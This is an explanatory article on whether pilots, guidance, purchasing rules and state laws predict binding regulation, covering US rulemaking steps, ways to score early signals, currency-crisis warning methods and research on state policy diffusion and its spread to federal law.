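# Leading indicators of regulation: can pilots, guidance, purchasing rules and state laws predict binding law?

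## What counts as an early sign of regulation, and how is its record scored?

A leading indicator of regulation is an observable event that tends to come before a binding law or rule and makes one more likely. Binding regulation means a statute or agency rule that people outside government must obey or face a penalty. Possible indicators include government trials, published advice and conditions on what governments buy. In federal countries, they also include state and city laws, which often come years before national ones. Forecasters have looked for early signs of regulation in fields including drones, ride-hailing, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence.

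Early signs of regulation are mostly of practical interest. Masur and Nash's *Promoting Regulatory Prediction* (2021) gives the example of an electricity firm choosing between a wind farm and a coal plant. The right choice depends on climate rules that the government may write years after construction starts, and politicians find it hard to close a coal plant once it is built. The paper considers prediction markets, stock-market hedging, machine learning, more open government and a couple of other remedies, and finds that none is a complete answer. Pilots and state laws are at least public. Scoring them as evidence means counting how often a law followed the sign and how often none did, and measuring how long the gap was.

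### How a law or rule comes to bind

In the United States, a statute starts as a bill that a member of Congress introduces. The bill goes to a committee, which receives far more bills than it can pursue, so its chair picks which ones get formal attention. Those may get a hearing, where witnesses argue over the bill's merits, and then a markup, where members vote on amendments and decide whether to report the bill to the full chamber. A floor vote follows if the chamber takes the bill up. In the Senate, a minority can hold a bill back by threatening endless debate, and ending debate usually takes three-fifths of senators. Both chambers must pass identical text, and the president then has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), many bills do not follow this order.

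Even after a bill gets past committee, it is more likely to fail than to become law. The Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024) traced the Senate bills that got past committee in the 115th Congress (2017–2018) and found that 31% became law, 24% as stand-alone laws and 7% as part of larger bills. Another 49% died in the Senate, and 20% passed the Senate but went no further. Counting only stand-alone laws would miss nearly a quarter of the bills that became law.

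An agency rule takes another route. Congress passes a statute that lets an agency fill in the details, and the agency's rules then bind the public as a statute would. The first public trace is usually an entry in the Unified Agenda, a government-wide list of the rules that agencies are working on. On a difficult subject, the agency may also publish an advance notice that asks the public questions before it makes a formal proposal. If the proposed rule is significant, the agency sends the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that checks rules against the president's priorities. A rule can count as significant if, for example, it is expected to affect the economy by $100 million or more or raises a novel legal or policy issue. The agency then publishes the proposal in the government's official journal, the *Federal Register*, and takes comments,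 usually for 30 to 90 days according to Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme (Harvard EELP, 2025). After reading the comments, it revises the rule, sends it to OIRA again if it is significant, and publishes the final text with its answers. With some exceptions, the rule takes effect no sooner than 30 days later, and even then a court can vacate it and Congress can overturn it (Congressional Research Service, *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, 2026).

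An entry on the Unified Agenda may add duties or remove them, so a reader needs to check which before treating it as a sign of new duties. Dobkin (2026), in *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda*, counted 3,954 entries, of which 1,437 were at the proposal stage, 985 at the final stage and only 96 at the stage before a proposal. Among the 173 active major rules (those with effects of $100 million or more a year), agencies had labelled 74 as deregulatory and 45 as regulatory.

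In the European Union, the Commission drafts a law, and the Parliament and the Council, made up of member governments, must both agree to it. A regulation then binds people directly, while a directive must first be written into each country's national law. In China, the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, but the cabinet and ministries also issue binding rules. A text with "interim" or "trial" in its title can carry penalties from the day it takes effect.

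### Signs outside the procedure

Much of what people read as a sign of regulation falls outside these steps. Guidance is a published statement, without the force of law, of how an agency interprets the law or what it recommends. A pilot is a time-limited trial of a rule, or of an exemption from one, in a few places or with a few firms. A regulatory sandbox is a pilot in which firms try out a product under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed. A purchasing rule binds only those who sell to the government. For example, an agency might refuse to buy laptops without a certain kind of encryption, while other buyers remain free to buy them. US law does not require notice and comment for guidance or government contract matters, so an agency can issue either quickly. It can often drop them quickly too, which is a reason to doubt that they commit anyone to a later rule.

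State and city laws are binding where they apply, so they are early signs only of what other places or the national government may do. Preemption, in which a higher government's law overrides or forbids the laws of a lower one, complicates the scoring. Congress might respond to ten strict state laws with one mild national law that cancels them all, or with a law that imposes no duties and only forbids the states to act. Only the first is binding regulation. Scorers have to decide how to count such cases before looking at the results.

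### Why a sign might come first

Sometimes an early sign precedes a law because it helps cause it. A pilot can produce the accident data that hesitant legislators wanted. Guidance can build support for a law, because firms that already comply have a reason to want the same burden on their rivals. When state laws differ, national companies complain of a patchwork, and some ask Congress for a single rule. In such cases, cancelling the pilot or repealing the state laws would make national regulation less likely.

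One event may also produce both the sign and the law. In 1968 an explosion at Farmington killed 78 coal miners, and Congress passed a mine safety act the next year, partly in reaction. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) reports that the Bureau of Mines, which had typically proposed three or four rules a year, proposed 11 in 1970, 21 in 1971 and 12 in 1972. If a mining state had tightened its own code in response to the explosion early in 1969, its law would have come before the federal rules and looked like a good predictor, but repealing it would not have affected those rules. Such a sign is still useful for forecasting as long as the shared cause keeps operating, but someone who launches a pilot in the hope of getting a law needs the pilot itself to have an effect.

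Formal steps towards a law, such as a bill's passage through committee or an agency's published proposal, predict it best. The law ordinarily has to go through them, and by the time an agency publishes a proposal, the idea has already survived the arguments inside the agency and often a review by the White House. Yackee and Yackee collected 2,792 proposals that the US Department of the Interior published between 1950 and 1990, and found that 88 to 89% became final rules. Interior's proposals may be more likely than most to become final. *Rulemakers' Professional Experience and Rulemaking Efficiency in U.S. Federal Agencies* (Liu, 2024) used rulemakings from 1999 to 2023 and estimated a rate a little over 70% for officials who had never worked outside government, rising to between 80% and 90% for those with the most outside experience.

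Formal steps don't give much warning. Of the Interior Department proposals after 1975 that became final, 65% did so within a year and about 90% within two. An agenda entry comes earlier, though estimates of how much earlier differ widely. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* puts the median at 401 days from first listing to final publication, for 361 major rules issued between 2005 and 2014. A study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, reported in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), found that an economically significant rule took about two and a half years, and over four years when there was an advance notice. Part of the gap probably comes from comparing a median with an average, since a few rules take more than a decade and raise the average.

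A proposal also does not fix the content of the final rule. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey compared 954 proposals with the resulting final rules, sentence by sentence, and found that 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable wording, and only 19% at the Interior Department. Leahey grants that some of the missing obligations presumably survive in different words, but the final rules also contained about 6,700 obligations that had no counterpart in the proposals. A proposal is therefore strong evidence that some rule is coming, but much weaker evidence of what it will require.

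Some final rules are never proposed. An agency may go straight to a final rule if it finds that asking the public first would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which federal agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31% of the final rules they issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed a basis of liability from its civil-rights regulations with no comment period before or after, relying on a separate exemption for matters of grants and contracts.

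### Scoring a sign

In an invented example, someone lists 200 policy questions, such as whether scooter firms should need a licence or landlords should have to test for radon, and waits five years. Governments regulate 20 of them. A sign such as a pilot had appeared for 50 of the 200 before any law did, and 15 of those 50 were among the 20 that governments regulated.

| Invented figures | Regulated within five years | Not regulated | Total |
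|---|---|---|---|
| Sign appeared | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| No sign | 5 | 145 | 150 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The base rate is how often regulation happens, whether or not the sign appears. Here it is 20 out of 200, or 10%. The hit rate is the share of regulations that the sign preceded, 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of the sign's appearances that a law followed, 15 out of 50, or 30%. A hit rate is easily mistaken for precision, which here would make the chance of a law after the sign look like 75% instead of 30%.

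The false-alarm rate is the share of unregulated questions in which the sign appeared, 35 out of 180, or about 19.4%. Some writers use the term for the share of alarms that are false, which in this table is 35 out of 50, or 70%. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, 75% over 19.4%, so the sign appears about 3.9 times as often before a law as it does where no law comes.

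That ratio shows how far to move a forecast, by multiplying the odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3.9 gives about 3.9 to 9, and 3.9 divided by 12.9 is 30%, the same as the precision in the table. If no sign has appeared, the chance drops to 5 in 150, a little over 3%. Unlike precision, a forecaster can use the ratio in a field with a different base rate, assuming the sign behaves the same way there, which may not be true. A ratio of 3.9 raises the chance to about 7% in a field where 2% of questions end in regulation, and to about 80% where half do.

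Percentage correct is a bad measure for rare events. A forecaster who predicted "no law" for all 200 questions would be right 90% of the time. One who predicted a law whenever the sign appeared would be right about 15 laws and 145 cases with no law, scoring only 80% despite knowing more.

It is better to have forecasters state probabilities and to score those. The usual tool is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a law, 0 for none) and averages the result over all the questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the law passes and 0.49 if it doesn't. In the invented table, a forecaster who gave every question the base rate of 10% would score 0.090. One who said 30% where the sign had appeared and 3.3% elsewhere would score 0.077, which is about 15% better. The improvement is modest for a sign with a likelihood ratio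 near 4 because most of the questions were unlikely to end in a law anyway.

Any score should also include lead time, which is the time between the sign and the binding regulation, and the window allowed for that regulation to follow. Even a reliable sign is of little use to a firm building a power plant if it arrives only a week ahead. The window matters because precision can only rise as it gets longer. In the Interior data, some 88% of the later proposals eventually became final. The timing figures cover only those successes, so the share of all proposals that became rules was about 57% within one year and 79% within two.

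### Studying only the laws that passed

The most common mistake is to start with a list of laws and look backwards for signs, which social scientists call selection on the outcome. In the invented table, this means seeing only the left-hand column, where 15 of the 20 laws had a pilot first. Pilots then look like excellent predictors because the 35 pilots that were not followed by a law are left out. Newspaper articles precede practically every law, but they also appear in practically every case where no law follows, so their likelihood ratio is about 1.

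In the Cato Institute's data, only 22 of 361 major rules came out with neither a proposal nor an earlier agenda entry, so at least one of these signs preceded about 94% of them, a high hit rate. But the data include only rules that agencies finished, not agenda entries that never led to a rule, so they can support claims about lead time or hit rate but not about precision.

Yackee and Yackee instead started with the proposals, searched for a final rule to match each one, and counted a proposal as failed if they found none. They point out that this still leaves some selection bias, because an agency may never propose a rule it expects to lose.

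### The signals method for currency crises

Economists have faced the same problem with currency crises, in which a country's exchange rate collapses or its reserves drain away, and their solution is a good model for scoring early warnings of regulation. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) tracks a set of economic indicators and treats any reading past a fixed threshold as a signal that a crisis might come within 24 months. Each month in each country then falls into one of four cells, like those in the table above, depending on whether there was a signal and whether a crisis followed in that time. Because a threshold set too low produces many false signals and one set too high misses many crises, Kaminsky and colleagues chose theirs to balance the two errors. They score each indicator by its noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided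 by the hit rate, or the inverse of the likelihood ratio. A ratio below 1 means that the indicator helps, and the invented pilot would score 0.26.

*Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) re-estimated the method on data up to April 1995 for 23 countries. The best indicator, the real exchange rate's distance from its trend, scored 0.25 (lower is better), while growth in stock prices scored 1.59, which is worse than chance. The paper then applied the fitted thresholds to the period from May 1995 to December 1997, which included the Asian crisis. With an alarm defined as an estimated crisis probability above 25%, the method gave an alarm in 25% of the months that came before a crisis. A crisis followed 37% of the months with an alarm and 24% of the months without one. The likelihood ratio calculated from the paper's counts is under 1.7.

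Berg and Pattillo still judged these forecasts better than guesswork, and Edison, who reworked the method at the US Federal Reserve in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, thought it did fairly well on some of the 1997–98 crises. A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms but misses more of the months before a crisis. When Berg and Pattillo counted only probabilities above 50% as alarms, five of the six alarms were right, but those five covered just 4% of the months before a crisis.

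Early signs of regulation are harder to score than early signs of currency crises. Nobody publishes a monthly series of policy questions, so someone has to choose which ones to include, and a list of hot topics will have a higher base rate of binding law than a list of everything. The cases also aren't independent. A single currency crisis can account for as many as 24 months in the "crisis" column, and similarly, fifteen states that copied one another's law provide much less evidence than fifteen that acted independently.

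Early signs are also hard to score because people react to them. Berg and Pattillo note that a government warned of a crisis may act to avoid it, so a warning system that worked at first could stop working once it was published. Companies also watch for signs of regulation, and they can lobby against it. Masur and Nash expect that if regulators forced firms to publish predictions of future rules, some firms would spend more on preventing those rules. If a pilot provokes a successful campaign against the law, it goes into the table as a false alarm.

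## Does a law in one state predict the same law in others?

When states copy one another, an early law in one state is a sign of later ones elsewhere. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it. Jack Walker began the modern study of policy diffusion in the 1960s, after supervising student interns at the Michigan state capital. According to his former student Baumgartner (2006), Walker noticed how often lawmakers asked agency officials whether other states had set a precedent.

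In *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, Walker (1969) scored states on how early they adopted 88 new programmes. For each programme, the first state to adopt it got 1, the last got 0, and the others got a score in proportion to how soon they acted. If the first state adopted a programme in 1920 and the last in 1960, a state that adopted it in 1930 scored 0.75. A state's average score across all the programmes measured its innovativeness.

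Boehmke and Skinner (2012), in *State Policy Innovativeness Revisited*, criticise the score for giving a state that had not adopted a programme a zero, the same as the last state that had, although the non-adopter might act the next year or never. Virginia Gray also objected in 1973 that the order in which states acted varied so much between policies and periods that a single average might mean little. The list is also a problem for forecasters because it leaves out state laws that never caught on. According to Wikisum's *Walker*, an unsigned set of graduate students' notes, each of the 88 programmes had been adopted by at least 20 legislatures before 1965.

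### The chance that a state adopts this year

*State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) examines how likely a state is to adopt a lottery in a given year. It applies event history analysis, which researchers in other fields use to study events such as deaths and bankruptcies. The method estimates the hazard, which is the chance that a state adopts the policy this year if it hasn't already. The data have one row per state per year, with a 1 if the state adopted the policy that year and a 0 if it didn't. A state drops out after adopting. A state that never adopts adds another 0 every year, so its inaction counts as evidence.

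New Hampshire adopted a lottery in 1964, and 26 other states had followed by 1986. Even so, only about 3% of the rows contained an adoption. Berry and Berry fitted an equation to them:

chance of adoption = Φ(−4.62 + 0.79E + 0.56M + 0.023I − 1.82F − 0.035R + 0.25N)

Φ turns the number in brackets into a probability, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below that number. E is 1 in years when the state elects a governor, and M is 1 in years that are neither an election year nor the year after one. I is income per head in hundreds of 1982 dollars. F is the previous year's budget surplus as a fraction of spending, so a deficit makes it negative. R is the percentage of residents who belong to fundamentalist churches, and N is the number of neighbouring states that already have a lottery.

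In an election year, a state with average income (89.5), average church membership (17.6), a deficit of 9% of spending and no neighbour with a lottery has a sum of −2.22, which gives a 1.3% chance of adopting one. Four neighbours with lotteries add 4 × 0.25, raising the sum to −1.22 and the chance to 11%. In the year after an election, the same four neighbours raise the chance only from 0.1% to 2.2%. Berry and Berry take this as support for the theory that neighbours matter most when politicians already have a motive to act, but the curve that converts the sum into a probability would produce some of this pattern whatever the data.

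Over a four-year term, with everything else held fixed, the yearly chances combine to about a 25% chance of a lottery for a state with four lottery neighbours and about 3% for a state with none. Neighbours' laws were a strong sign, but a lottery was still unlikely in any single year. The figures come from an equation fitted to the same adoptions they describe, and Berry and Berry did not test it on later years. The equation also does not fully separate neighbours' influence from shared causes, because it accounts for similarities between neighbours only as far as income, religion and budgets capture them.

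### Why a law spreads

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied three kinds of antismoking rule in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000, and found evidence of four mechanisms: learning, competition, imitation and coercion. The signs to watch for probably depend on which mechanism is at work.

If governments learn from earlier adopters, they need time to see results. A forecaster would look for published evaluations of the first few laws and expect a bad evaluation to stop the spread. Competition can spread a law without any evaluation. For example, a state without a lottery loses revenue when its residents drive across the border to buy tickets, so a forecaster would watch for lost revenue or business near the border. Competition can also hold a law back, for instance if a city fears that a smoking ban would send diners to the next town.

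Imitation means copying a government because of its standing, regardless of the policy's results. In Shipan and Volden's data, cities imitated larger cities, and this effect was the shortest-lived of the four effects. A forecaster would watch the most prominent governments and give less weight to their example as it ages.

Policies can spread through coercion by a higher level of government. A state can require its cities to act or forbid them to, and the national government can offer money to states that adopt a policy. When Congress created Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, it offered to pay 50 to 83% of each state's costs. The money became available in January 1966. Within a year 26 states had joined, and nearly all had joined within four. In cases like this, the grant conditions predict adoption better than neighbouring states' actions do.

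Learning, competition and similarity can all lead neighbouring states to adopt the same law, so it is hard to tell from a map of adoptions which one was responsible.

### What predicted the spread of 602 state policies

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, applied event history analysis to 602 policies that states adopted between the 1950s and 2020, on subjects from abortion to bicycle helmets. Most came from an existing database of state laws, and 53 from laws that economists had studied in working papers. For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, DellaVigna and Kim checked whether the states that had adopted it were mostly similar to that state. They measured similarity by distance, demographic and economic make-up, the Republican share of the presidential vote, and party control of the state government.

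Their measure compares the number of similar states that have adopted a law with the number expected by chance. Suppose 16 states have passed a law and Ohio has not. Chance alone would put about 5 of the 16 among the 15 states nearest to Ohio. If 5 are there, the measure is 0.01, and if 10 are, it is 0.998. Because the measure always runs from −1 to 1, the coefficients are comparable across the four kinds of similarity. A higher coefficient means that adoption by similar states was a stronger predictor.

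| Decade | Nearby states | Demographically similar states | States with similar presidential votes | States under the same party control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 1980s | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 1990s | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 2000s | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 2010s | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

DellaVigna and Kim conclude that proximity was the best predictor before 2000 and that party has been since. The table clearly shows that party became more predictive, but the evidence that proximity used to be the best predictor is weaker. Demographic similarity did as well in the 1990s and slightly better in the 1980s, and the differences are well within the margin of error.

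A coefficient of 0.64 means that moving from 0 to 1 on the measure multiplies the odds of adoption by about 1.9. In the 2010s the average chance that a state would adopt a given policy in a given year was about 5%, so heavy adoption among states under the same party would raise it to about 9%. With all four measures at 1, the chance would be about 23%. The same calculation with the 1970s coefficients, starting from that decade's 3%, gives 6%. Other states' laws have become better predictors, at least where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers. In states with divided government, adoption by other divided states did not help predict whether a state would adopt a policy.

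To test whether states under the same party pass the same laws because their voters want the same things, DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of voters' policy views, along with migration between states. In the data since 2000, the coefficient on presidential vote fell from 0.41 to 0.29, while the one on party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They infer that the change comes more from the parties than from the voters. The expansion of Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act fits that reading. The federal government paid at least 90% of the cost, but the states that declined tended to be Republican ones where a larger share of residents would have qualified.

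The strongest evidence that party control has an effect of its own comes from 118 occasions between 1990 and 2020 when one party gained full control of a state. Over the next four years, the yearly chance of adopting a policy that leaned toward that party rose by about 2 percentage points relative to policies that leaned the other way, a large effect given a base rate of about 5%. Policies with no partisan lean were no more likely to be adopted than before, and 141 similar changes between 1950 and 1989 had no detectable effect. So since 1990, state elections have been an early sign of laws that one party favours.

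Population and income predicted neither which states acted first nor which followed sooner, even though drafting a new law takes staff and money. California introduced the most new policies, but Texas and Florida ranked in the middle and the small state of Connecticut was near the top. The only demographic trait that helped with prediction was the share of residents living in cities. Since 1990, a state one standard deviation more urban than average has introduced about 0.15 more new policies a year, compared with an average of 0.58.

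Laws also spread faster than they used to. Of 148 policies that began between the 1950s and the 1970s, 43% had more than ten adopters after ten years, compared with 67% of 46 policies that began after 2000. The share with 11 to 20 adopters grew most clearly, while the share with more than 20 did not rise significantly. This is consistent with many laws spreading quickly through one party's states and then stalling.

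These findings describe past adoptions, because DellaVigna and Kim fitted their model to the whole record without holding back any years to test its forecasts. They also left out policies with fewer than five adopters and ended each policy's data in the year of its last adoption. The model can therefore rank the states that might adopt a law next while the law is spreading, but it cannot show whether the spread is about to stop.

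### Laws that never leave home

*What Happens in Your State Doesn't Stay in Your State* (Jordan 2019) covers ballot measures from 1902 to 2016 whether or not they spread, which avoids selecting only those that did. Nearly half never reached another state, and almost three quarters passed in fewer than a handful of states. When Jordan dropped the measures that had spread narrowly or not at all, the estimated effect of learning from other states doubled.

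Jordan's count covers ballot measures, which voters decide, and ordinary statutes may spread more or less often. It is still a sensible starting point for a law that only one state has passed. By that count, the chance that at least one other state will follow is a little over half, and the chance that the law will spread widely is well under a third.

### Forecasting a spread that is still under way

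Most forecasters have to work from an incomplete record of state adoptions. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, tested how far such a record can mislead. For each of 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted, they fitted an event history model to the early adoptions. They then added later adoptions one year at a time, refitting the model until they reached the end of the record, so that only the study's end year changed.

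The estimated effect of neighbours' adoptions swung widely until about 20 states had adopted, then levelled off, but its statistical significance kept changing. By convention, researchers call an effect significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during criminal proceedings, the neighbour effect was not significant with 30 adopters, became significant soon afterwards, was not significant with 40 and was significant again with 48. For tougher shoplifting penalties, it was significant once, early on, and then disappeared. The neighbour effect was significant at some stage for only 22 of the 83 policies.

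Similarity in ideology gave steadier estimates, but their statistical significance was just as erratic. For anti-hazing laws, the effect was significant when there were between 16 and 19 adopters, but not after that. Some early findings do hold up as more states adopt a law. Berry and Berry found a neighbour effect when 27 states had lotteries, and it was still there, though smaller, when 44 states had them by 2013. But an early study of medical marijuana laws by Mallinson and a co-author found that they spread between ideologically similar states, and that effect disappeared when the pair updated the study.

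One explanation is that early and late adopters act for different reasons. The first few states may follow a regional leader, while the last few give in after nearly every other state has acted. A model fitted halfway through a law's spread averages the effects of only the reasons that have applied so far.

A forecast for a law that 12 states have passed should therefore not rest on a model fitted to those 12 and projected forward. Estimates pooled across hundreds of policies, like DellaVigna and Kim's, are a safer starting point. Mallinson and Jansa point to partial pooling, which estimates a separate pattern for each policy but draws on data from the others. They also warn that even pooled data include policies that are still spreading.

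If one party controls all 12 adopting states, the likely ceiling is closer to the number of states that party governs than to 50. The Health Care Compact, which asked Congress to hand health policy to its member states, had attracted only four states, all conservative, when researchers studied it in 2016. If the 12 include states under both parties, a wider spread is more plausible, as happened with ride-hailing laws. Statisticians can also estimate which states will never adopt a law, using "cure" models that medical researchers built to account for patients who will never relapse. But a state that seems likely never to adopt may still do so after its politics change.

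### Model bills and other signs before adoption

Copied text in bills can give forecasters a warning before the first few states adopt a law. Trade associations, advocacy groups and professional bodies write model bills, which legislators in many states can introduce with few changes. The practice is old, and Walker mentions a model statute from a druggists' association that seventeen states copied. Today the Uniform Law Commission drafts nonpartisan model laws for the states, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, whose members include conservative legislators and companies, drafts partisan ones.

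Observers can spot a model bill as soon as a group publishes it, and again when text-comparison software finds near-identical wording in several legislatures. The bill's sponsors are another clue, because if they belong to a group with members in a dozen other legislatures, those members can easily introduce it there too. DellaVigna and Kim suggest that such groups may be part of the reason party now predicts adoption so well, but they leave the question open.

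Introducing a bill takes little effort, however, so the same wording in ten states may only mean that one group has a sympathetic legislator in each. How often copied bills become law is unknown, because the main database of state policies records adoptions and not proposals. Until someone counts the failed model bills too, a copied bill is better evidence of where a law will be debated than of where it will pass.

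Forecasters may also notice a change in how people discuss a policy before a state adopts it. Gilardi, Shipan and Wüest (2021), in *Policy Diffusion*, looked at which aspects of smoking restrictions people emphasised in each state. The emphasis on some aspects rose or fell as restrictions spread among the states whose policies that state tends to follow. But the study measured how other states' laws affect the discussion, so it does not show how likely a change in discussion is to lead to a law.

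### Diffusion between countries

Governments also copy each other across borders, and Gilardi's *Transnational diffusion* explains this by the same four mechanisms. Mallinson and Jansa know of no large international dataset comparable to the one for the American states, so it is much harder to find out how often a law in one country reaches a second or a tenth. Similar laws don't prove influence either. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion, which is a process, from convergence, in which policies grow more alike for whatever reason.

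The best-known claim about laws spreading between countries is that other countries adopt European Union rules, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. A foreign firm has to follow EU rules to sell in the EU, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Like firms that already follow an agency's guidance, it may then support a similar law at home so that its rivals have to follow the same rules.

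Data protection is the usual evidence that a law in one state predicts similar laws in others. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, and Brazil passed a broadly similar law that August. The EU also lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate, which gives other governments a reason to match its rules. But seven years later the United States had still not passed a general federal privacy law, even though it trades heavily with the EU and many of its firms already had to comply with the EU's rules.

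If firms choose to follow EU rules worldwide, foreign governments may see less need to pass similar laws. Data protection became the standard example of EU rules spreading because it did spread, so it is a poor guide to EU rules in general.

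## Do state laws predict national law?

People often read a growing number of state laws as a sign that Congress will act. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (Connor and Clauset, 2018) tested this idea on 170 policies that began in the states, of which 81 (48%) became national.

That base rate is high partly because of how they built the list. They took 85 policies from Walker's data, 95 more from Boehmke and Skinner's and six from a Bloomberg article. They then removed 15 on which the federal government had acted first or in the same year, along with alcohol prohibition, which many states adopted and then reversed. At least 20 state legislatures had adopted each of Walker's programmes, so nearly half of the list contains no laws that only a few states adopted. If the list had included another 170 policies that stopped spreading early, and 10% of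 those had become national law, the base rate would have been 29%.

Connor and Clauset also count national actions that are not binding regulation. Their examples include the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, a statute that funds DNA collection from people arrested for felonies, and the executive policy that lets some immigrants who arrived as children stay in the country. None of these puts a duty on people outside government. The share of state policies that led to binding national regulation must therefore be below 48%, but the paper does not distinguish between types of national action, so it is unclear how far below.

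### Which state policies become national

Connor and Clauset described each policy with 40 yes-or-no features. These covered its subject, the period and region in which it began, and traits of the first state to adopt it, such as whether that state was among the five richest or most liberal. Other features recorded whether states with a reputation for innovation, such as California, were among the first five adopters.

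They fitted a model to three quarters of the policies and used it to predict the outcomes of the rest, rotating the quarters until every policy had a prediction. Over 1,000 random splits, the predictions were right 57.3% of the time on average. Always guessing "no" would have been right 52.3% of the time, so using the 40 features added about eight correct predictions out of 170. A second model that could pick up more complicated patterns did no better.

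The weak signal may have come largely from health policy. Nine of the 14 health policies that began after 1980 became national, but Congress passed five of them in the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and the other four in a single 1996 statute, so they are closer to two decisions than to nine.

A forecaster therefore has little reason to expect a national law just because California passed a state version first. But the features describe a policy's origins and leave out national politics. Connor and Clauset note that they had no measure of public support or the president's position, either of which could matter more than where a law began.

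They also counted how many states had each policy just before it became national. The average was 24.8, but the numbers were spread almost evenly from 1 to 50, so the average doesn't suggest a tipping point at half the states. Nearly as many policies became national with fewer than 13 states or more than 37 as with a number in between. The 40 features could not predict this number either, and guessing the average every time was more accurate than every linear model.

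Reaching 25 states may not raise a policy's chance of becoming national. About 40 of the 81 policies that became national had already done so by then, leaving about 40 still to come. If all 89 policies that failed to become national also reached 25 states, 40 of the 129 policies still waiting, or 31%, would go on to become national, compared with 48% of all the policies. If only 30 of the failures reached 25 states, the figure would be 57%. The threshold analysis covers only the successes, so it can't show which figure is closer.

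### Forecasting the year

Connor and Clauset next tried to predict when a policy would become national from the dates on which the first few states adopted it. They assumed that the number of states follows an S-shaped curve, with slow growth at first, then fast growth, then slow growth again as few states remain. If one state starts the process, their equation simplifies to:

N(t) = 50 / (1 + 49e^(−rt))

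N(t) is the number of states with the policy t years after the first one adopted it, and r is the growth rate. While few states have the policy, the number grows by a factor of about e^r each year, so r = 0.35 means about 42% growth a year. The formula gives 1 at t = 0, but Connor and Clauset let this starting value vary slightly to get a better fit.

Suppose Congress or a court acts once T states have the policy. Setting N(t) equal to T gives 49e^(−rt) = (50 − T)/T. Turning both sides upside down and taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

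t = ln(49T / (50 − T)) / r

Massachusetts became the first state with same-sex marriage in 2004. In a logistic model with a growth rate of 0.35, the number of states would reach a threshold of 25 after ln(49)/0.35, or 11.1 years. That gives 2015, the year the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide. The rate of 0.35 is illustrative, and other rates give quite different years.

| Threshold | Growth rate 0.25 | Growth rate 0.35 | Growth rate 0.5 |
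|---|---|---|---|
| 13 states | 2015 | 2012 | 2010 |
| 25 states | 2020 | 2015 | 2012 |
| 37 states | 2024 | 2018 | 2014 |

To allow for this uncertainty, Connor and Clauset repeated the calculation 1,000 times. Each time they drew a random sample of the adoption dates, shifted each date by a random amount of about a year, refitted the curve and picked a threshold at random from those of past national policies. The forecast is the spread of years in which the 1,000 curves crossed their thresholds.

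A curve fitted to the dates when the first five states allowed same-sex marriage gives a 39% probability of national legalization within two years of the actual date, 2015, and an 18% probability of legalization in 2025 or later. For laws restricting the sale of medicines used to make methamphetamine, which Congress adopted in March 2006, a curve fitted to the first five states also gives a 39% probability of adoption within two years of the actual date. Using ten states lowers this to 26%, because another 15 states acted in 2005 alone, a much faster pace than the earlier dates suggested.

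Connor and Clauset consider these forecasts very accurate. But they chose two policies that had already become national, so the tests show only how well the method predicts the year of a law that is certain to come.

### A forecast that can't be "never"

The paper also forecast when two state policies would become national. Nine states had legalised recreational marijuana by July 2018, and the median forecast for national legalisation was 2023. Twenty-five states had "stand your ground" laws, which let people use deadly force in self-defence without first trying to retreat. The median forecast for a national version was 2023 using all 25 states and 2025 using the first five.

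Neither prediction has come true. In late November 2026 the Drug Enforcement Administration was still fighting cannabis companies' lawsuits over its rules for rescheduling marijuana, as Angell reported in *DEA pushes back on cannabis biz lawsuits over rescheduling rules* (2026). Rescheduling moves marijuana to a less restrictive legal category but does not legalise it for recreational use. No national "stand your ground" law appears to have followed either.

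Two misses are weak evidence against the forecast dates. The forecasts that used all the available states gave a 28% to 50% chance that a national marijuana law would come after 2026, and a 31% to 50% chance for a national "stand your ground" law. If the two were independent, the chance that both would come after 2026 was between 9% and 25%.

The bigger problem is that the method can't predict that a policy will never become national. The growth rate is always positive, so the curve always climbs towards 50 states. Every threshold comes from a policy that did become national, so every threshold is below 50 and every curve eventually crosses it. The method therefore gives every policy a 100% chance of eventually becoming national, although 89 of the 170 policies in the same paper had not.

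A simple fix is to multiply the forecast by the share of state policies that become national. If that share is 48%, the forecast chance of national marijuana legalisation by the end of 2023 falls from about 50% to about 24%. Legalisation didn't happen, so the Brier score improves from 0.25 to about 0.06.

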